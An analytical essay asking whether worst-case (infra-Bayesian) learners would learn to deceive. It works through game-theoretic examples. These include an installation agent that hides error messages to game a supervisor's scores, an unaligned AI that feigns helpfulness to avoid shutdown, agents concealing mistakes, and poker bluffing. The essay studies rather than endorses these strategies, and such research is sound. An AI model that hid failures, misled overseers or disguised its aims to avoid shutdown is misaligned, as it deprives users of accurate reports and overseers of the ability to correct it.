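# Would a general learner built on worst-case theory learn to deceive?

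## The worry, and the ideas needed to test it

A general learner is an agent that starts with little knowledge of its environment and is meant to learn to act well across a very wide class of environments. This is a familiar goal in artificial intelligence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, equates general intelligence with the ability to solve arbitrary solvable problems. Some theories judge such a learner by its worst-case performance, as though an adversary had chosen its environment. The worry is that an agent that plans as if against an enemy might come to treat everyone it meets as one, and might therefore lie and manipulate. Testing this worry requires ideas from game theory, online learning (the study of learners that must act while their data are still arriving) and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that builds worst-case reasoning into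 its hypotheses.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how an incentive to mislead can arise. A software agent installs graphics drivers for a user and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. A human supervisor reads the log and scores the work, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well. The agent can run the second installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

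In their scoring, a full installation is worth 11 points, the drivers alone 1, and a failure that shows in the log −4. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one, so suppose it is worth −5. Suppose also that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a supervisor who sees the short log thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure. The supervisor then values the short log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Honest logging gets an average score of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, which is also its true value. Hiding errors gets an average score of (11 + 0.4)/2 = 5.7, but its true value is (11 − 5)/2 = 3. Training on the supervisor's scores therefore selects for hiding errors.

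With these numbers, honest logging scores better only once the supervisor's suspicion passes five in six. In experiments with a simulated supervisor, Lang and colleagues found that the learned behaviour switched at the threshold their formula predicts. But too much suspicion also distorts training. When the installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent ought to stop after the drivers, but a very suspicious supervisor sees that honest stop as a probable cover-up, so training favours a pointless attempt with full logging.

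In this example, the supervisor wants working software, and the agent maximises an ordinary expected score without considering the worst case. Neither is an enemy. An incentive to deceive can therefore arise without adversarial theory, so the question is whether adversarial theory strengthens that incentive, weakens it or leaves it unchanged.

### Deception, manipulation and Machiavellian strategies

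What the agent learns in such a case is a policy, a rule that says what it does after every possible history. Whether a policy deceives depends on the definition. Deception means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not itself hold. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turn this philosophical formula into something one can check in a structural causal game, which is a diagram of who observes what, who decides what and who gains what, with probabilities attached. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

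- the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
- the signaller does not believe it.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention in terms of behaviour rather than states of mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently if the effect had been going to happen anyway.

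Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the army knows which it is, and its opponent wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gains 2 if it is not attacked, and another 1 if it does what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In one equilibrium (a set of policies where no player gains by changing only its own), the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gains 2 by defending, but would gain only 1 by retreating because the opponent would attack. The weak army therefore deceives its opponent, which acts as though the army were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise. The army defends in order to prevent that attack. Since the army defends whether it is strong or weak, defending does not express a belief that it is strong.

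The definition excludes some ways of misleading. If a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but the channel is so noisy that the other vessel gets it wrong, the submarine has not deceived it, because it did not intend the error. A tennis umpire who miscalls a ball does intend the player to believe the call, but this isn't deception either, because the umpire also believes it.

The installation agent fits the definition less neatly, because the definition treats belief as all or nothing and a supervisor who keeps a 10% suspicion does not quite act as though certain. Ward and colleagues concede that a continuous measure might be more precise. The supervisor's remaining suspicion hardly makes the agent honest, and looser definitions clearly count the agent as deceptive. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that have learned to mislead, defines deception as systematically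 producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth, and does not require the system to have literal beliefs or goals.

An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), defines deception even more broadly. It counts as deceptive a system that is rewarded only for accuracy and so reports a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for its human operator to use, even though the human's ignorance is a side effect. The stricter definition better suits the present worry, which concerns a learner that misleads others *because* doing so earns it more reward.

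Manipulation is broader than deception. It means steering another agent's choices by shaping what it believes or learns, with or without false statements. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They also think manipulation probably has to be covert, since they count influence that a person notices and willingly accepts as persuasion.

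An agent follows a Machiavellian strategy if it deceives, manipulates or breaks promises whenever doing so benefits it. A single beneficial lie is therefore not enough to show that an agent follows such a strategy. A long record of kept promises does not rule it out either, because keeping each promise may have benefited the agent more than breaking it.

### The argument in steps

No single text seems to state the worry as a thesis. It is better to treat it as an argument whose premises come from different literatures:

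1. Worst-case theory models the environment as an adversary.
2. Against an adversary, concealment and misdirection pay.
3. A general learner finds what pays.
4. So a general learner built on worst-case theory learns to deceive.

That worst-case theory models the environment as an adversary is nearly true by definition. Write V(π, e) for the value that a policy π achieves in an environment e, and w(e) for the weight that the agent's prior, its starting set of probabilities, gives to e. The two ways of judging a policy are then:

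Average case (Bayesian): choose π to maximise Σₑ w(e) · V(π, e)

Worst case (maximin): choose π to maximise minₑ V(π, e)

The Bayesian agent weights each environment by its probability, while the maximin agent judges a policy only by the admissible environment in which that policy does worst. This amounts to letting an opponent see the policy and then pick the worst environment for it. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* calls this opponent Murphy and describes him as a malevolent deity who controls the environment.

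Worst-case reasoning is appealing because a Bayesian agent can go permanently wrong if its prior gives no weight to the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this the misspecified prior problem and illustrates it with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes they are independent. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the agent will settle on predicting each at close to 50%. It will never learn the pattern, however much data it sees, because its prior ruled the pattern out. A worst-case guarantee over a broad set of environments does not depend on the prior weights being right.

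Good average performance can also hide bad worst cases. FAR.AI, a research organisation, pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that even superhuman game-playing systems had proved highly vulnerable to opponents that attack their weaknesses.

The two rules can disagree about honesty, and sometimes maximin is the one that favors it. Suppose the installation agent has no idea how suspicious its supervisor is, so the probability that the supervisor assigns to a hidden failure could be anything from 0 to 1. Honest logging scores 3.5 regardless. Under the same assumptions as before, hiding errors scores 6 with a wholly trusting supervisor and 3 with a wholly suspicious one. An agent that gives every level of suspicion equal weight expects 4.5 from hiding errors, so it hides them. A maximin agent compares the worst cases, 3 for hiding and 3.5 for honest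 logging, and logs honestly.

This is a toy calculation, and its result reverses if the range of possibilities is narrower. If the agent knows that suspicion never exceeds one half, hiding scores at least 4.5 and the maximin agent also hides. So the effect of worst-case evaluation on honesty depends on which supervisors the agent considers possible.

The claim that concealment and misdirection benefit an agent comes from game theory, which has good examples of it. In the 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues describe a shutdown game between an overseer and an AI system that is equally likely to share the overseer's aims or not. The system gains 10 for staying on and loses 10 if the overseer shuts it down. It also gains 1 for acting according to its type (helping if it shares the overseer's aims, not helping if it doesn't) and loses 1 for acting against it. An unaligned system that doesn't help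 reveals its type and is shut down, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it helps, it stays on and gets −1 + 10 = 9. In equilibrium, every system helps and the overseer never shuts one down. The overseer gains 1 for a right decision and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it averages 0, whereas it would average 1 if every system acted according to its type.

The same paper also describes a case that limits the claim. An AI system in a nuclear command centre, whose overriding goal is to avoid a launch, can pass on or withhold an intelligence report it has not read. The human will retaliate against an incoming attack but would rather not strike without cause. If an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the system passes it on. If an attack is less likely than not, the human would not launch without the report, so the system withholds it. The system's goal conflicts equally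 with the human's in both situations, but concealment serves that goal only in the second. The premise therefore holds only sometimes, and the conclusion does not follow for every learner.

The premise that a general learner finds whatever behaviour increases its reward is the most natural of the premises and also the easiest to overstate. Carroll and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. A system may fail to pursue a form of influence that would increase its reward because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it has settled on a policy that small changes cannot improve. The length of time over which it optimises also matters. A recommender system cannot addict a user in a single step, but it might over many.

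Some deceit also requires a model of other minds. Alon, Barnby and colleagues note that a manipulator must create false beliefs and hide its intentions, which it can do by simulating how others think. Simpler deceit doesn't require this. The installation agent doesn't have to represent its supervisor, because the scores lead it to suppress the error message. A truly general learner should overcome many of these limits, but only where its experience lets it discover what would result from influencing others.

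### Three kinds of adversary

Another weakness in the argument is its use of the word "adversary". The opponent in worst-case theory is not necessarily one that a learner would benefit from misleading.

The adversary in maximin evaluation is imaginary. Theorists include it to guarantee that if a policy does tolerably well in the worst environment the assumptions allow, it will do at least that well in the real one. The adversary's choice is by definition the worst one for the agent's policy. It has no beliefs that the agent could make false, so the agent gains nothing by concealment or misdirection against it. A learner that plans this way may still mislead the people in its environment, but whether it does depends on how those people might respond, as the installation case showed, and can't be inferred just from the use of an adversary in the formula.

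But a real opponent with incomplete information, like the one in the war game, can be wrong about the army, and the army gains when it is. This gain depends on the gap in knowledge. In the 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues prove that no agent has an incentive, as they define it, to signal a fact to a target that already observes it. They also prove, for two players, that the target does best under a truthful policy as long as the other player affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. When there is such a gap and interests conflict, misdirection can be part of optimal play, as in the standard example of bluffing in poker.

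The adversary can also be a training partner that is also learning. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Ward and colleagues cite negotiating agents that learned to deceive through self-play, although nobody had designed them to. According to *AI Deception*, the agents pretended to want items they didn't, so that they could later appear to compromise by giving them up.

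Unlike an imaginary adversary, a partner of this kind can hold false beliefs, but it also adapts. Once a trick has worked, the partner has a reason to discount the same signal later. Whether a deceptive habit lasts may then depend on how quickly each side adapts, what else they can gain from each other, and whether training rewards the partner for catching the trick.

The supervisor who reads the installation log fits none of these descriptions. Like an opponent at cards, the supervisor is real and lacks information, but the supervisor wants the installation to succeed. The agent gains from the supervisor's error only because its reward depends on how the work looks. Many of the people a general learner deals with could be in the same position. The relevant facts about them are what they can observe and what the learner gains when they are wrong.

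## Agents that plan against an imagined adversary

Infra-Bayesianism is the theory that relies most on an imaginary adversary. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel to address a problem learning theorists call non-realizability. As Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, a learner searches a space of hypotheses for the correct one, but the real world is more complex than any of them.

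### Why no hypothesis matches the world

A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the learner itself. The world contains the learner, so no such hypothesis can describe the world completely. A perfect self-model would also create a paradox, because the agent could look up what the model predicts and then do the opposite. Other agents raise the same difficulty. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that if Omega, a powerful predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

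A Bayesian agent is nevertheless certain that one of its hypotheses is true. Since all of them are computationally simple, Kosoy calls this a dogmatic belief that the world is simple. The resulting mistake was fairly harmless with the alternating coin. But suppose a coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. An agent that thinks the flips are independent, and that starts with every bias equally likely, estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). After seven flips it has seen five heads, so its estimate is 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. Its estimate then falls to 6/17, just before sixteen heads. However much data it sees, the agent ends each run favouring the outcome it has just seen, right before a longer run of the other.

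Broadening the set of hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes policies that do well in every environment the learner considers but fail in one it doesn't consider. Suppose the learner considers only environments that a machine with finitely many states could produce. It then sees a sequence with a symbol that causes a loss at every square-free position (a number not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a harmless symbol everywhere else. Every hypothesis gives this sequence a vanishingly small probability. A policy that acts absurdly whenever it sees the sequence therefore loses almost nothing under any hypothesis, so the usual guarantees allow it.

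### From sets of distributions to a policy

The infra-Bayesian remedy is to allow hypotheses that leave some details unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For one uncertain event, this could be an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. For an infinite sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every even bit is zero" is the set of all distributions that make the even bits zero with certainty. The odd bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could generate. The sets are convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member.

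A Bayesian could average over such a set, but the average would be a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits that the agent has no basis for making. The agent has Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which means that it has a set of possibilities and assigns no probabilities to them.

The agent still needs to put a value on what it might receive, and it uses a lower expectation. For a payoff f and a set of distributions H, this is:

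E_H[f] = inf over μ in H of E_μ[f]

Here μ is a distribution in the set, and inf (infimum) is essentially the minimum. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, a ticket that pays 10 if the event happens has a lower expectation of 3, and a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't happen has a lower expectation of 5.5. These values add up to only 8.5, but the two tickets together pay 10 for certain, so lower expectations favour hedging. With a single probability, the values would always add up to 10.

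The minimum is over distributions, so the agent assumes only that the event has the least favourable probability in the interval, not that the event will go against it.

What happens also depends on what the agent does, so let H(π) be the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows when the agent follows policy π. With U for total reward, the maximin choice is the policy π that maximises:

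inf over μ in H(π) of E_μ[U]

Murphy is a name for the "inf" in this formula.

If the agent applied the formula to everything it couldn't rule out, it would have no basis for choosing, because something terrible could follow any action. What prevents this is a prior over hypotheses. If hypothesis Hᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy is:

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (inf over μ in Hᵢ(π) of E_μ[U])

The agent averages across its hypotheses as a Bayesian would, and takes the worst case only within each one. A hypothesis that doesn't constrain Murphy at all gives every policy the same terrible value, so only the hypotheses that do constrain Murphy affect the choice. One of them might set a very low upper limit on the chance of a fatal accident in the next few seconds, and an agent that learned this would not plan for such an accident. Kosoy told Filan that if the real world lies inside one of the sets,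 the agent will learn this and exploit it.

This partly fixes the square-free failure. Suppose one hypothesis requires the harmless symbol at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves Murphy free elsewhere. The square-free sequence fits it. If the agent's policy acted absurdly on that sequence, Murphy would produce the sequence on purpose. He would give up little by doing so, because the sequence has the harmful symbol at about 61% of positions and the hypothesis allows it at two thirds at most. The policy would then have high regret under this hypothesis, where regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. An agent that has learned to keep its regret low under the hypothesis therefore can't act absurdly on the sequence, even though the hypothesis describes only part of it.

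### A working implementation

Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present a first proof of concept for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Their agent stores only the corner points of its set, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. In each round it calculates the worst expected value of every candidate policy, picks the policy for which that value is highest, takes an action and updates. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution and ran it on four two-armed bandits (slot machines whose arms pay out at unknown rates), where it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

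They then tested it on a bandit with Knightian uncertainty. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an unknown mechanism resets the probabilities of a reward every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst-case probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm and averages at least 0.4. The ranges imply that its expected reward is at most 0.3 a round below the better arm's, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can fall 0.5 below.

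The comparison shows less than it seems to, because the Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The test also doesn't involve any real learning. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second arm even if the first keeps giving higher rewards, because the mechanism might be luring it.

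Another experiment did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported losses over 100 rounds imply that this chance was about 1% per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was safe or risky, and ordinary probabilities for which arm was better.

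| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian with an accurate prior did just as well in the risky worlds, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage was protection against a bad prior. That protection made it do badly in the safe worlds, where its median regret was 39.6 out of a maximum of 40 because it avoided the better arm nearly all the time. Aryal and colleagues also concede that their regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks as play continues. These problems are small and contain no one the agent could deceive, but they do show that maximin produces cautious behaviour.

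### Murphy and the people in the environment

An agent of this kind has no reason to lie to Murphy, who has no beliefs to falsify. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes it explicit that he knows the agent's policy, so the minimum already takes any bluff into account. (A card player who knows an opponent's strategy but not the hidden card is in a different position, because that player can still guess wrong.)

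However, Murphy can mislead the agent by causing less harm than he could for a while, so that the agent learns the wrong lesson and he can hurt it more later. A policy with low regret has to withstand such tricks, so planning against Murphy encourages an agent to be wary of deception by others.

That wariness has limits. *Performance guarantees* also describes an environment that sends the agent messages in Morse code, promising a large reward if it keeps taking a low-reward action until some later turn. The reward never comes, and the next message contains an apology and a new promise. A Bayesian agent can keep falling for this if its prior makes such messages very unlikely unless they are true. An infra-Bayesian agent can too, if its prior is similarly contrived.

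An example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* suggests how an infra-Bayesian agent might deal with a real opponent who can outpredict it. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet on the answer, which pays $1.10 if right and costs $1 if wrong. For each question, yes and no are equally likely. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether he is right. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the correct ones, and picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average he gets 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Every bet then has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she protects herself from a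 manipulative opponent by declining to bet, which doesn't require her to mislead anyone.

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents trivially achieve optimal performance in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because they already imagine themselves in such a game. She expected a weaker guarantee for other games but had not yet proved it. A later proposal, infra-Bayesian haggling, deals with repeated bargaining between such agents.

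Whether the agent would treat everyone as an enemy also depends on its prior. Suppose being open with people is worth 1 if they behave as they usually do, and 0 in the worst case under a hypothesis that they exploit openness. Being guarded is worth 0.3 either way. If the agent gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of w, being open is worth w overall, so the agent is open unless the hostile hypothesis has more than 70% of the weight. An infra-Bayesian agent can be hostile to everyone, but only if its prior and experience make hostility look like the better policy.

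An agent that plans against Murphy, its imagined adversary, can still deceive the people in its environment, even though it can't deceive Murphy. Suppose a sales agent learns that a certain buyer almost never checks a car's mileage. Murphy can then make the buyer check only rarely, so lying about the mileage has a higher worst-case value.

Suppose an agent gets 10 for an undetected lie, −20 for a detected one and 4 for honesty, and knows only that the probability of detection, d, is between 0.05 and 0.4. The expected value of lying is 10 − 30d. In the worst case, where d is 0.4, that is −2, so a maximin agent is honest and gets 4. A Bayesian agent that puts d at 0.1 values lying at 7, so it lies. A Bayesian agent that puts d at 0.225, the middle of the range, values lying at 3.25 and is honest too.

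As with the installation agent, a narrower range can reverse the result, so more experience with people who are trusting could make this agent less honest. If it learns that d never exceeds 0.15, lying is worth at least 5.5, and it starts to lie. It can also start to lie without being certain of such a limit. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis that d may be as high as 0.4, and the rest to the hypothesis that d is at most 0.1. The value of lying is then −2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 9w, so the agent lies once w falls below one third.

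Pessimism can also discourage openness. Suppose an agent must decide whether to disclose a mistake. Disclosure is worth 6 if the listener is lenient and −10 if the listener is harsh, while concealment is worth 1 for certain. If the probability of harshness is h, the expected value of disclosure is 6 − 16h. If h can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the worst case for disclosure is −2, at h = 0.5, so a maximin agent conceals the mistake. A Bayesian agent that puts h at 0.2 expects 2.8 from disclosure, so it discloses.

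Concealment of this kind counts as deception if the agent keeps quiet so that the listener will falsely believe there was no mistake. Even when the concealment isn't deceptive, the maximin agent is less open than the other agent.

In both examples, the maximin agent chooses the option with the better guaranteed result. The riskier option was lying in the first example and disclosure in the second. So whether pessimism makes an agent more honest depends on whether telling the truth or hiding it is riskier for the agent, and the people it deals with can influence that. If they could assure the agent that the probability of harshness never exceeds 0.3, disclosure would be worth at least 1.2, and the maximin agent would disclose. Lowering the average probability while the maximum stayed at 0.5 would not have this effect.

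### When the environment responds to the policy

In these examples, people respond to what the agent does, but they can also respond to what they expect it to do. Aryal and colleagues mention human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous vehicle drives, and users who adapt to the known behaviour of a recommendation system. In such environments, outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or it can take both the opaque box and a transparent one. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, the transparent box contains $1 and a filled opaque box contains $10. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor's accuracy is α, the expected reward is:

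10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Switching from taking both boxes (p = 0) to taking one (p = 1) changes the expected payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected payoff is $9 for taking one box and $2 for taking both. In simulations, the infra-Bayesian agent always chose the better policy. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Pessimism also seems to contribute little to this result. The agent chooses well because it evaluates whole policies and allows the contents of the box to depend on them.

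The same arithmetic can apply to honesty. Suppose a client trusts an adviser only if she predicts that he will report honestly. Her trust is worth 10 to him, and lying is worth an extra 1 whether she trusts him or not. If her predictions are more than 55% accurate, he does better by being predictably honest.

Many ordinary learning agents would miss this. Aryal and colleagues cite a result by James Bell and co-authors about agents that learn the value of each action separately. In environments like these, those agents can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies that still look best once the environment has responded to them. Honesty isn't ratifiable for the adviser, because once the client has decided whether to trust him, lying always increases his reward by 1.

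An infra-Bayesian agent can learn to behave as though others predict it correctly. As Kosoy explained to Filan, one of the agent's hypotheses lets the predictor make any prediction, but gives the agent infinite reward if a prediction is tested and turns out false. This hypothesis is consistent with everything the agent sees, because a good predictor's predictions never turn out false. Murphy, the imagined adversary, tries to minimise the agent's reward, so he never chooses a false prediction. The agent therefore picks the policy that is best if the predictions are correct.

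In a later version, the hypothesis makes a false prediction impossible by representing it as an empty set of distributions, over which the infimum is infinite. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops a more general mathematical framework for problems of this kind.

To be predictably honest, the agent must also stick to its policy when the time comes. Kosoy's example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, who can predict what the agent will do, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950. But an agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay after seeing heads. Omega predicts this, so the agent gets nothing on tails.

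Infra-Bayesianism avoids this through its update rule. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, the agent attaches a scale λ and an offset b to each distribution μ and values a payoff f at λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the rule adds the reward expected in those histories to the offset instead of discarding it, so the agent keeps following the policy it judged best at the start. This is similar to keeping a promise when breaking it would now bring more reward. The promise was worth making because others expected the agent to keep it.

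One limit to the incentive for honesty is that it depends on what the other party can predict. The adviser benefits from being honest if the client can somehow read his policy. But if she judges him by his manner or his record, he benefits from making those look good, which he may be able to do while being dishonest.

The other limit comes from the theory. Kosoy told Filan that the approach works only under pseudocausality, the condition that the agent's results must not depend on what it would do in situations with zero probability. A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent can violate this condition, and so can ordinary trust. An adviser usually knows whether the client has trusted him before he decides whether to lie. Suppose Murphy makes the client predict a betrayal, so that she withholds her trust. The adviser then never gets a chance to prove her wrong, which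 would give him infinite reward. In this worst case, honesty earns him no more than dishonesty, so he has no reason to choose it.

A little noise in the client's choices solves the problem. If she occasionally trusts the adviser regardless of her prediction, an honest adviser will sometimes prove a prediction of betrayal false, so Murphy has to avoid that prediction. The agent could instead add noise to its own actions. Kosoy noted that learning algorithms often need such noise anyway to explore, but she found the solution a little hacky.

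### Objections to planning for the worst

Critics most often object that infra-Bayesianism is too pessimistic, and the results in mostly safe worlds support them. One reply is that the Bayesian agent did better there because its prior was accurate, and no real-world agent has a prior that contains the truth. That is a fair point about Bayesianism, but it doesn't show that infra-Bayesian agents will do well. *Performance guarantees* concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", though they improve on the classical ones.

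The same essay illustrates the weakness with an agent that has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand. Then several good things happen that none of its hypotheses can explain. The agent has no plan for a world in which Murphy is so generous, and its guarantees no longer rule out touching the stove again.

A reply published with *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, as early chemists did when they played with dangerous substances. The essay's author answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times. The reply's author then proposed stricter requirements that would rule out such behaviour, but found problems with them. The same author tentatively suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because touching it could always turn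 out to have an unexpected benefit. If that is right, then by the same reasoning an honest agent might sometimes lie to find out what happens.

Another objection concerns the monotonicity principle, under which an agent acts as though no event had negative value. The principle first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, but critics argue that it also follows from infra-Bayesianism itself if each additional copy of the same bad experience matters less than the one before. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about any part of the universe it knows nothing about, so it assumes that those parts are already full of every kind of suffering. Causing one more instance then adds almost nothing. But the agent doesn't assume that good experiences are already plentiful, so creating one counts in full, and the agent might therefore torture someone to give a child an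 ice cream.

Someone who thinks that every copy matters equally can reject the argument, although infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes the opposite. One could also accept the principle but argue that its effects would be mild, because resources spent on causing suffering could have gone towards creating happiness. This is not very reassuring when causing harm takes almost no resources, as is often true of a lie. Even if the agent's designers had given it a goal that counted the suffering its lies cause as bad, the agent might treat that suffering as negligible.

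## Why optimal play bluffs when information is private

An agent can't bluff Murphy, but a real opponent may know the agent's policy without knowing the agent's cards. This private information is enough to make bluffing part of the maximin policy in many two-player zero-sum games.

### A game with one bet

Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses a game that resembles the last round of betting between two poker players. Suppose the pot holds 1. One player, the bettor, draws a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can check, in which case the player with the better hand wins the pot, or she can bet 1. If she bets, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 of his own. If he calls, the player with the better hand wins everything.

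With a winning hand she should always bet, since a bet never earns less than a check. Her policy therefore comes down to q, the probability that she bets with a losing hand. Her average earnings are:

If he always folds: ½ · 1 + ½ · q = ½ + q/2

If he always calls: ½ · 2 − ½ · q = 1 − q/2

A caller who knows q picks whichever response leaves the bettor with less. If she is honest and bets only her winners (q = 0), he folds and she earns 0.5. If she bets every hand (q = 1), he calls and she again earns 0.5. As q rises, she earns more if he folds and less if he calls, and the two payoffs are equal at q = ½, where she earns 0.75 either way. The maximin policy is therefore to bet every winner and half the losers. Even if he knows this policy, he can't tell which of her bets are bluffs.

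His best policy is to call half the time. A bluff then wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so it is worth 0, the same as checking. Her winning hands earn 1 when he folds and 2 when he calls, or 1.5 on average. Since she holds a winning hand half the time, she earns 0.75 per deal. The bluffs themselves earn nothing, but they make him call often enough that her good hands earn more than the pot.

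The right amount of bluffing depends on the stakes and on how likely the bettor is to have the better hand. For a pot of K, a bet of 1 and a probability P that the bettor has the better hand, *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a bluffing probability of (1/(1 + K)) · P/(1 − P) and a calling probability of K/(1 + K). With K = 1 and P = ½, both are ½, as above. With K = 1 and P = ¼, she should bluff with a sixth of her losing hands. In both cases a third of her bets are bluffs, because that is the share at which a caller who risks 1 to win 2 breaks even. When K = 1 and P is above ⅔, fewer than a third of her bets are bluffs even if she bets every hand, so she bets every hand and he always folds.

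Further rounds of betting make the bettor's private information more valuable. The formulas of Ferguson and Ferguson imply that when each bet equals the pot, and winning hands are rare enough, every round multiplies her earnings by 1.5. With P = ¼ and a starting pot of 1, betting only winners earns 0.25, while optimal play earns 0.375 with one round and 0.5625 with two. In the two-round game, she starts a bluff with 5 in 12 of her losing hands and, if her opponent calls, bets again two times in five.

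Maximin also limits how much she bluffs. She could earn 1 against someone who always folds by betting every loser, or against someone who always calls by never bluffing. The maximin strategy earns her 0.75 against either. With it, she misleads a trusting opponent less than a player trying to exploit him would, but she also keeps bluffing against a suspicious opponent when honesty would earn her more.

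### Poker with three cards

Only one player has a secret in the one-bet game, but Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a game in which both do. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player antes 1 and draws a card, and the first player then bets 1 or passes. If she passes, the second player may bet, and she then bets or passes in response. A player who passes when facing a bet loses the ante. After two bets or two passes in a row, the higher card wins.

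Neither player should ever call with a 1 or fold a 3. Beyond that, the second player has only one optimal policy. If the first player passes, the second player bets with a 3, bets a third of the time with a 1, and passes with a 2. If the first player bets, the second player calls a third of the time with a 2.

The first player has a whole family of optimal policies. She can open with a bet on a 3 with any probability γ she likes, so long as she also:

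- bets on a 1 with probability γ/3;
- passes on a 2, and calls with probability γ/3 + 1/3 if the second player then bets.

Every policy in this family loses an average of 1/18 per hand when the second player plays well, and no other policy does better.

Kuhn pointed out that the solution contains two kinds of misdirection, bluffing (betting with a 1) and underbidding (passing with a 3). If γ is 1, the first player never underbids, but she bluffs with a third of her 1s. If γ is 0, she never bluffs, but she passes with every 3. None of her optimal policies avoids both. The second player has to bluff. According to Kuhn's payoff table, if he never bet with a 1, she could secure an average gain of 1/18 instead of a loss of 1/18.

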